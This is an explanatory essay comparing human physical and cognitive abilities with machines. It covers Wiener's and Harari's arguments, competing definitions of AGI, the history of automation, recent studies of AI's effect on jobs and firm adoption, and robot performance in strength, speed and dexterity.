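# Human physical and cognitive abilities compared with machines, and when machines might match human cognition

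## Two kinds of ability, and what it means for machines to match them

Writers on automation commonly divide human abilities into physical and cognitive. Physical ability is the capacity to act on the world with the body, and includes force, speed, endurance, precision and dexterity (skilled handling of varied objects). Cognitive ability is used to process information through perceiving, remembering, learning, reasoning, planning and using language. Machines surpassed human strength long ago and now match or beat people on many cognitive tasks, but ordinary manual work remains hard for them.

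Cognitive parity is the point at which machines do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. AI at or near that point is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the term has no agreed definition. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently.

### From the arm to the brain

The division matters because an argument about as old as the electronic computer rests on it. In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". His example was that a laborer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected the next revolution to devalue the human brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions".

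Skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first industrial revolution, and Wiener thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. But he expected that once the second revolution was complete, a person of mediocre attainments would have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

Wiener had in mind a fast computer connected to sensors and motors, not limited to taking in and putting out numbers. Photoelectric cells and thermometers can supply its readings, it can drive motors in response, and strain gauges can measure how the motors moved. The computer then serves as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, which Wiener thought needed only the sort of engineering effort that had gone into wartime radar. His later book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, concludes that "the machine plays no favorites between manual labor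 and white-collar labor".

Seventy years after *Cybernetics*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) that information technology and biotechnology together might push billions of people out of the job market. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, his essay for *The Atlantic*, gives his reasoning. Machines used to compete with people mainly in manual skills, so displaced workers could move into cognitive work. Now machines are starting to compete in cognitive skills too, and nobody knows of a third kind of skill in which people will always keep an edge.

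Wiener's version is more cautious, since it puts routine decisions at risk but leaves work for highly skilled people. Harari's covers whole categories of ability, and its last step rests on nobody being able to name a third field beyond the physical and the cognitive. That does not show that machines will take over all cognitive work, as Harari partly concedes. *A New Useless Class?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a passage in which he expects human intelligence to stay far ahead of computers in numerous fields for some time, with new creative jobs appearing as routine mental ones disappear. Whether machines took over work in the order the argument supposes is a question for the history of automation. A more basic problem is that physical and cognitive abilities do not separate as cleanly as the argument needs.

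### Where the division leaks

Seeing depends on the brain as well as the eyes. Wiener describes how the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch was designing a device to let blind people read print by ear. Turning printed marks into tones was already an old technique. The hard part was making the same letter produce the same pattern of sound at any size, which meant recognizing its shape. When the neuroanatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw the diagram of the apparatus, he asked whether it showed a layer of the visual cortex.

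Gripping is similar. In a magazine article that shares the book's title, Wiener (1948) considers what happens when someone picks up a pencil. Only an expert anatomist knows which muscles are involved, and even the anatomist cannot will them to contract one by one. The person decides to pick up the pencil, and the nervous system then reduces the remaining distance stage by stage, partly outside consciousness. Engineers call this process feedback, in which a system measures how far it is from its target and uses that error to steer the next movement.

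Feedback needs sensation, and Wiener saw the effects of its absence in people with artificial limbs. The limbs of the 1940s replaced the support of a lost leg and tried to replace its power, but they gave no feeling. Someone with a jointed artificial leg could not adequately sense where the knee and ankle were, and so walked unsurely on rough ground. According to Wiener, a person who loses a thumb loses considerably more sensation than one who loses a whole leg at the hip, which suggests that the hand is as important for sensing as for handling objects.

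Some of the control lies outside the brain. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth cut the brain or spinal cord of cats, then made a loaded thigh muscle tremble. The tremor's rhythm depended much less on the load than they had expected, and much more on the loop of nerves that runs from the muscle to the spinal cord and back. Wiener called these results "established or very probable" and was still trying to confirm them.

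The steam shovel took over the force of digging, but a person still sat at the levers, watching the bucket and judging the ground. The machines of the first industrial revolution largely replaced muscle and left much of the perceiving and steering to people, so a fair amount of what is called manual skill was cognitive work all along. The first step of Harari's argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. Machines surpassed people early in strength and repetition, but never in all physical work.

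### A plumber's visit

Consider a plumber who comes to fix a leak under a kitchen sink. The job comes apart into six steps.

| Step | What the plumber does | Physical ability | Cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Works out from the stain, the drip and the customer's account which joint has failed | Little | Perceiving, remembering, reasoning |
| Planning | Decides what to shut off, which parts to fit and in what order | None | Planning |
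| Reaching | Gets an arm and a wrench past other pipes to a joint half out of sight | Precision, dexterity | Perceiving, steering the arm |
| Feeling | Finds out by touch whether the thread has caught | Dexterity | Perceiving |
| Turning | Tightens the nut enough to seal it without cracking it | Force, precision | Judging resistance, knowing when to stop |
| Explaining | Tells the customer what went wrong and how to avoid it | None beyond speech | Using language |

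Every step in the table takes some cognitive ability. Only the middle three demand much of the body, and strength isn't the main difficulty in any of them. An AI system that works from photographs and a description could plausibly help with diagnosis, planning and explaining. The other steps need a body and something able to control it, and machines lag in this area. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, found in a 2026 review that robots already deliver food and move goods through warehouses commercially, but that most robotic handling and assembly is still done only in the lab.

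The example also shows that the word "cognitive" is ambiguous. Taken literally, cognitive parity would include the reaching and the feeling, because the nervous system controls the hand. Forecasters often use the word more narrowly, for work that a person could do at a desk and deliver as words, figures or code. They usually call this work "non-physical".

*The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, an essay on what would follow from AGI, argues that a system able to do any remote job could probably operate robots too, given suitable motors and joints, which the essay takes to be fairly easy to build. If that is right, machines might match people at all work soon after matching them at non-physical work. But the argument is about a machine that does not yet exist, and it assumes that skill at desk work carries over to physical work, which is in doubt.

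### What counts as matching people

A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but nobody concludes from this that machines have matched human ability. That claim is about all tasks, or nearly all. How many tasks are left out matters a good deal, because if a system does nine-tenths of an accountant's tasks, an accountant is still needed for the rest. It also matters whether one system has to do everything or whether a thousand specialized machines could meet the standard together.

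Then there is the choice of which people to match. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has collected several published definitions of AGI, and they vary widely on this point:

- A definition from 1997, written in the context of international security, covers essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 sets the bar at outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". It leaves open how much "most" is.
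- A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, from matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks to outperforming every skilled person.

*A Definition of AGI* sets another standard, which is to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. A machine could match the average adult at law and medicine and still be of no use to a hospital, because a doctor needs much more medical knowledge than the average adult has.

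According to the sive.rs notes on *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari argues that because computers are easily joined into a single network, the fair comparison is between a group of people and a network rather than between one person and one machine.

Ability is also distinct from cost. A system that translates as well as a good translator but costs ten times as much has matched her ability without threatening her job. Feasibility is distinct from adoption, since courts, hospitals and firms can take years to start using something that already works. A forecast that doesn't specify which of these it predicts cannot be proved wrong, because the forecaster can decide afterwards what it meant.

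### Five definitions side by side

The best-known forecasts settle at least some of these choices in writing. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses two definitions. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The wording says "machines", in the plural, so no single system has to do it all. Respondents had to think about feasibility and not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with serving on a jury. (That exemption is perhaps the nearest thing to the third field that Harari could not find: work for which people want a person.)

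The second is full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. As worded, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers AI Impacts asked about occupations gave much later dates than those it asked about tasks. Respondents either saw a difference that is not in the wording or did not think the wording through, so their answers depend on more than the definition. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers to the two questions instead of showing the task answers alone.

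The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey of AI experts and proven forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and its definition keeps to desk work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
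- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor.

Secondary accounts of this definition differ, possibly because the institute's own post contains a second version in a footnote. That version requires beating "the top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which raises the standard of skill, makes the share of tasks less precise and drops the cost limit. The two conditions in the main text are more complete and a better guide. Panelists estimate when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so strictly speaking they are forecasting one another's opinions.

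Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, has two questions on AGI, and both replace the idea of a job with a short list of tests. The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the site later renamed it *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. A single unified system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do:

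- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which;
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

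The harder question omits the word "weakly". Longterm Wiki's copy of the *Metaculus AGI Question* and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors it on a prediction market, give its criteria, which "at least some humans" can meet. In this version, the Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who are told to unmask the machine. The system must average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each. It must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people. Manifold's text, which is an older version, also requires at least 75% in every field of the question set.

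Conditions like the two-hour length and the hostile judges make a large difference. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports an experiment in which people talked for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. By most standards GPT-4.5 passed that Turing test, but forecasters can learn little from that about the two-hour test.

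| Definition | What machines must do | Human yardstick | Cost limit | Robots required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes, by implication |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Yes, by implication |
| AGI (LEAP panel) | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | No |
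| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, one of them a video game | Typical college-educated person | None | No |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, one of them assembling a model car | Some humans can do each | None | Yes |

HLMI and FAOL both include the plumber's work, although neither definition mentions a robot. The LEAP definition excludes it, so a system could meet that definition even if no machine could fix a sink. Metaculus' harder question does require a robot, but assembling a known kit once is much easier than working in a stranger's kitchen. The five definitions also can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. A system that outperformed the best lawyers at twice their price would be within LEAP's cost limit but too expensive for HLMI, and one that passed all of Metaculus' tests might still be unable to hold any job.

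Evidence on when machines might reach any of these points comes from the history of automation, tests of robots and AI systems against people, and theories about what the brain computes and why some skills are hard to mechanize. Forecasters also extrapolate measured trends and survey experts. The accuracy of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust current ones.

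## The history of automation, from muscle to routine calculation to expert work

Harari assumes that machines took over physical work first and have only now started on cognitive work. That outline roughly fits the last 250 years, but some machines did mental work very early, and people kept using horses, drive shafts and clerks for decades after the replacements went on sale.

### Water, steam, horses and motors

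In 1771 Richard Arkwright began spinning cotton by water power at Cromford, in the English Midlands. Steam engines of the time mostly pumped water out of mines, as Thomas Newcomen's had since 1712. James Watt patented a far more economical engine in 1769 and in the 1780s adapted it to turn machinery, so factories no longer had to be built beside rivers. The switch to steam was slow, and in American factories it did not overtake water power until about 1870.

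Horses kept their work when steam power first spread. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to an essay by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Railroads took over the long journeys, but horses still hauled freight to and from stations. The number peaked at about 26 million in the later 1910s. By 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had spread, it had fallen to three million.

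Few people in 1915 seem to have expected tractors to replace horses entirely. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a tractor sales booklet from that year, which said some horses "will always have to be kept" for light jobs, and a farming magazine that promised the tractor would relieve the horse only of its heavy burdens. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses. Even in 1940, a majority of American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules.

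Electric motors took about as long to spread. Thomas Edison opened his power station in lower Manhattan in 1882. A factory at the time had one big steam engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. The first owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter single-story building, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building or something close to it, so owners whose old buildings were still sound waited. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and did not supply half until about 1920.

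### Calculators, looms and clerks

Inventors began mechanizing mental work before engines replaced muscle. In 1642, 70 years before Newcomen's steam engine, Blaise Pascal began building a machine that added and subtracted, to help with his father's tax accounts. Hardly anyone bought it, and calculating machines sold in significant numbers only from the 1850s. Weaving a figured silk had required an assistant who pulled the right cords for each pass of the shuttle. In his loom of 1804, Joseph Marie Jacquard replaced the assistant's knowledge of the pattern with a chain of punched cards. The American horse population kept growing for more than a century after that.

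Machines could do some mental work very early, provided it was narrow and fully specified. To mechanize more of it, people had to break it into tasks that were, and they had started doing this well before electronics. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced enormous tables of logarithms by dividing the labor. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group turned them into instructions, and several dozen people who needed only to add and subtract did the sums.

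Until the middle of the 20th century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Frey's slides, *The Future of Work*, quote Alan Turing's 1950 description of the human computer, who is "supposed to be following fixed rules" and may not deviate from them in any detail. A job that fits this description is already close to being a computer program. The American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to take over the calculation of artillery tables from women at the University of Pennsylvania, who were using desk calculators. Even so, NASA employed human computers into the 1960s. Insurers and banks began moving payrolls, premiums and check sorting onto computers in the 1950s, and over the following decades computers took over more clerical work, one procedure at a time.

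### The routine-task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) turned this pattern into a theory that economists could test. They argued that the computers of their time followed explicit rules, and they called a task routine if someone could write it down as such rules. Routine and nonroutine tasks can each be manual or cognitive, which gives four kinds of task.

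| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |
| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, calculation, a bank teller's standard transactions. Computers replace people. | Diagnosis, legal writing, managing. Computers make people more productive. |

The model behind the table is short. Let L_R be the labor that people put into routine tasks, L_N their labor in non-routine tasks, and C the amount of computing. Output is then

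Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1.

The model adds routine labor and computing together because either can do the same work, so no employer will pay a person more for routine work than the computer costs. Non-routine labor multiplies this sum, so it becomes more valuable as computing becomes plentiful. If β is one half and cheap computers quadruple the sum, an extra hour of non-routine labor becomes worth twice as much. The model predicts that people will move from routine to non-routine tasks as computers get cheaper.

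Autor and colleagues checked this against data on the tasks in American jobs from 1960 to 1998. Within industries, occupations and education groups, greater computerization was associated with less routine manual and cognitive labor and more non-routine cognitive labor. They estimate that the model accounts for 60% of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks done within occupations that kept the same name, such as secretary.

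This is good evidence about software that people write by hand, but it never marked a permanent limit on what machines could do. Autor and colleagues defined routine tasks as those that someone can state as rules, and machine learning doesn't need the rules to be stated. An engineer trains the system on examples and may never know what rule it has learned. Frey lists diagnosis, document review, translation and driving among the non-routine tasks that machine learning has since reached, and two of those are in the table's right-hand column.

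### Three supposed bottlenecks

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne identified three things that engineers could not yet automate: perception and manipulation in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was automatable. They then fitted a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine ratings of each job, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of computerization for all 702 occupations in their data. About 47% of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70%, which Frey and Osborne classed as high risk.

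Sketches in slides by Osborne illustrate how jobs differ in the social intelligence, creativity, and perception and manipulation they require. A public relations specialist needs much more social intelligence than a dishwasher, a fashion designer much more creativity than a court clerk, and a surgeon much more perception and manipulation than a telemarketer. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) summarizes the results, with construction work at high risk, installation, maintenance and repair at medium risk, and management, finance, education, healthcare, arts and media mostly at low risk.

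The 47% figure is an estimate of what machines might technically be able to do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two", although it became famous, wrongly, as a forecast of lost jobs. It also assumes that each occupation is either automated entirely or not at all. The economist James Bessen objects in a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, that nearly all automation takes over some of an occupation's tasks and leaves the others.

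Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, counted tasks instead. They called a task exposed if a large language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 judged which tasks met that definition. They estimated that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% have at least half. Exposure reached every wage level and tended to be greater in better-paid jobs. This measure doesn't distinguish a worker who gets more done from one who loses the job, and it relies on judgments of what should be possible, not on timed work.

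Clerical jobs such as bookkeeping clerk, file clerk and bank teller are high in both rankings. The rankings differ for some manual and expert jobs. Construction laborers were rated high risk in 2013 but are near the bottom of the exposure ratings, while software developers were rated low risk in 2013 but are at the top.

The three bottlenecks have fared differently:

- Perception and manipulation turned out to be two bottlenecks. Software now recognizes images and speech well, but robots still handle unfamiliar objects badly outside controlled settings.
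- Creative intelligence has given way at least in quantity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, economists whose own study comes up below, cite work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. They cite another study in which generated pictures crowded out existing sellers on a stock-image site. Neither says much about the best human work.
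- Social intelligence has given way in short conversations, as the five-minute Turing test showed. It has held better where the work depends on a relationship. Family therapists, social workers and sales managers can all work remotely, yet their AI exposure is relatively low.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

If language models can do expert work, or the simpler parts of it, employment figures should eventually change. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for a change in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues.

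Across all ages, the sample shows no sign of mass displacement. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. The gap arose because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more of them.

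Employment of young workers fell in occupations where usage records show that people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but it did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude for help. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models replace this knowledge and complement the tacit knowledge that people pick up on the job.

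Some of their own checks weaken the result, as they acknowledge:

- In a longer sample that starts in 2018, adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimate, from 18% to 9%. Education may be the route by which AI has its effect, or it may be a separate cause.
- When they allow for interest rates, education and remote work all at once, one version of the estimate drops to about 5%, with a margin of error that easily takes in zero.
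- In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 2 percentage points, against 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources do agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is the likelier cause. They assembled 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job ads from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to generative AI are largely those people can do from home (rank correlation 0.77). Remote work could hurt beginners even without AI, since it makes them harder to supervise and slows their learning.

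Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict the fall in junior hiring when considered separately. By 2025, the junior share of hiring was about 5 percentage points lower in occupations that scored two standard deviations higher on either measure. When Lambert and Schindler estimated the two effects together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect lost most of its size and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found a similar later fall in junior hiring at firms and in regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Research reported by Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the entire rise in relative youth unemployment to fields that allow remote work.

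The timing also supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. The two teams may disagree partly because one defines "junior" by age and the other by position and résumé.

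Entry-level office jobs have become harder to get, and AI is probably part of the reason, though nobody has established how large a part. Remote work may have contributed by making these jobs easier to automate. Forked Lightning suggests that it broke junior jobs into separate, written-down tasks that software could then take over. If so, remote work divided office jobs much as Prony divided the calculation of logarithms into simple steps.

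### More code, but not much more software

Generative AI has gone further in software development than in any other field, so software should show most clearly what happens when machines take over much of expert work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, and tracked three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

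With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use). They wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, so most of the gain was lost between writing the code and releasing it.

Demirer and colleagues blame the steps people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, so more of one does very little to make up for a lack of the other. If a stage depends equally on code and human review, and review stays fixed, then at this elasticity doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

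The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Within those limits, it suggests that a machine can take over most of the typing in an expert job and leave the expert nearly as necessary as before. It gives no reason to think that people will keep doing the remaining steps. If AI learns to review code reliably, the bottleneck will move or disappear, and output could jump.

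### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Bureau's data, reports 17.3% for the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% for the survey ending on October 4, 2026. Large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports an average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees over the six surveys to early October.

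Comparisons over longer periods can easily mislead because the Bureau keeps changing its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and around 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It now asks about "any of its business functions", which covers much office work that the old wording excluded. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name does not seem to have confused many respondents, as the figure for November 1 was 25.0%.

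A firm that uses AI may use it very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on the same survey, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three business functions or fewer. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. This share is much higher than in the other survey, probably because the samples and questions were very different. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

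Few firms have rearranged their work around AI systems, much as factories in 1900 replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts. The lack of measured effects mostly reflects this, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do.

### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, took a pessimistic view of these changes. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that the machines that displaced muscle are followed by machines that "take over the functions of the human nervous system". A year later, in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses had before tractors replaced them altogether. In the longer passage quoted in Fabius Maximus (2015), he argues that any worker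 who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced by a machine, and that machines will perform more and more complex mental functions.

High output per worker does not prove that workers are safe from replacement. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, imagined a statistician who divides a constant harvest by the falling number of horses. By this measure, horses look more productive every year, even as they come closer to being useless.

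Economists have several replies, one of which is that technology creates new tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the strongest way in which machines complement people, and much of today's work did not exist in 1900. But new tasks have gone to people because people could do them and machines couldn't. If machines matched human cognition, they could do a new cognitive task as soon as anyone thought of it. The reply holds until machines reach that point, which may take a long time.

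Comparative advantage can give people work even when a machine is better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. Suppose that in a day a machine can translate 1,000 pages or draft 100 contracts, and a person can translate 10 pages or draft 5 contracts. For each contract drafted, the machine gives up 10 pages of translation and the person gives up only 2, so as long as machine time is scarce, more gets done if the person drafts some of the contracts. But the machine could draft the person's 5 contracts in a twentieth of a day, so if a machine-day costs $20, nobody will pay the person more than $1 for the day's work. Wiener's laborer with a pick and shovel was in the same position as horses, which farmers got rid of when their work no longer covered the cost of feed, even though they still had a comparative advantage in some tasks.

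Bessen found that, by 2010, automation had eliminated only one of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 had disappeared because of falling demand and five because their technology became obsolete. The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but operators kept their jobs for a while because passengers took about five decades to get comfortable with it.

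Partial automation can add jobs. In the 19th century, machines took over more than 98% of the labor in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, as Bessen recounts in his RIETI column. Their number could grow only if people bought more than 50 times as much cloth, which they did because it had become so cheap. Computers fit this pattern. Bessen (2015) found in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that since 1980, occupations that use computers have grown faster than others, even when the work is highly routine, though some of that growth came at the expense of other occupations.

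All this evidence concerns machines that did part of a job. Bessen himself says that completely automating a job necessarily reduces employment in it. Forecasts of cognitive parity concern the complete automation of cognitive work, so his evidence doesn't count against them. Employment of horses had grown for 60 years by 1900, while canals, railroads and the telegraph each replaced some of their work and made the rest more valuable. Then the internal combustion engine replaced horses in nearly everything.

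The comparison with horses has weak points. Horses offered mainly pulling power, while people offer many abilities. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people are a deeply social species who want one another's company, which was not a reason for hiring horses. That desire could sustain demand for human workers in a good deal of work after machines can do it, but it doesn't affect whether machines can match human abilities.

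### Direction and dates

The fact that machines overtook muscle is weaker evidence than it seems that they will overtake the mind. Pulling and lifting come down to a single physical quantity, power. A laborer can sustain about 75 watts over a working day, and any engine that delivers more outperforms him, whatever its design. Cognitive work has no comparable unit. Machines also haven't overtaken all physical abilities, since people are still more dexterous after two and a half centuries of mechanization. By strict analogy, then, machines would come to do most cognitive work and leave a remainder of unknown size.

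The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that automation tends to move in one direction. Machines eventually took over tasks that people could state as rules, and with machine learning they have begun to take over tasks for which people can only supply many examples. Work has rarely gone back from machines to people. Several proposed limits have also failed, including the non-routine boundary and at least parts of the three bottlenecks. This does not prove that machines will take over every task, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a task is a permanent exception.

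This history is very little help in predicting when machines might match human cognition. Motors, tractors and elevators took 40 or 50 years to come into general use after working versions existed, but those delays don't measure how long it took to develop the machines. About two centuries passed between Newcomen's pump and the tractor, and 77 years between ENIAC and ChatGPT, and no rule connects the two intervals.

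Delays in adoption matter for forecasts of jobs, as opposed to abilities. They may be shorter this time, because software doesn't need a new building, and surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put use of AI among American workers at nearly 50%. But reorganizing a firm takes longer than signing up for software, so desk jobs would probably change some years after machines match people at the work.

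## What robots can do with their bodies

An ordinary car engine delivers up to about 100 kilowatts, as much as roughly 1,330 laborers working at 75 watts each. This comparison overstates the engine's advantage, because 100 kilowatts is its maximum and 75 watts is a laborer's all-day average. A car cruising on a highway needs perhaps 15 kilowatts, which equals the output of 200 laborers. A laborer does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in eight hours, and an electric motor can do the same amount with about ten cents' worth of electricity.

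People do better against machines on some measures other than power. The figures below for force, precision and energy are rough.

| Quantity | People | Machines | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained power | About 75 watts over a working day | About 100 kilowatts from a car engine | Machines |
| Peak force | The strongest lifters raise about 500 kilograms | An ordinary forklift raises 2,000 kilograms or more | Machines |
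| Speed on two legs | 100 meters in 9.58 seconds | 100 meters in 8.64 seconds | Machines, since 2026 |
| Endurance | A working day, with meals | Weeks on mains power, but about two hours for the best four-legged robots on a battery | Depends on the power supply |
| Precision | A steady hand trembles by about a tenth of a millimeter | An industrial arm returns to the same point within a few hundredths of a millimeter | Machines, if nothing has moved |
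| Energy use | Muscles turn about a fifth of food energy into work | Electric motors turn about nine-tenths of their electricity into motion | Machines |
| Touch | Sensitive skin over the whole hand | Delicate, expensive sensors, which many robots lack | People |
| Dexterity | Handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places | Mostly handle familiar objects in places arranged for them | People |

Machines outperform people in raw output but are worse at skilled handling, where the object may be soft, slippery or in the wrong place. A factory arm can repeat the same weld thousands of times, more precisely than any person, but without extra sensors it will keep welding at the same spot even if the car body is out of position.

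### Races in Beijing

Robots overtook people at running only in 2026. In April, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, against a human record of about 57 minutes, according to indy100's *China's humanoid robot smashes half marathon world record* (2026). At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The same robot took 21.50 seconds a year earlier. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) reports that the winner of the 1,500 meters beat the human record by more than a minute.

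However, the sprinters could not stop. In the opening heat, both leading robots ran into a thick mat behind the finish line. Tiangong Ultra then stumbled into the crowd, and Honor's robot was carried away on a stretcher, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026).

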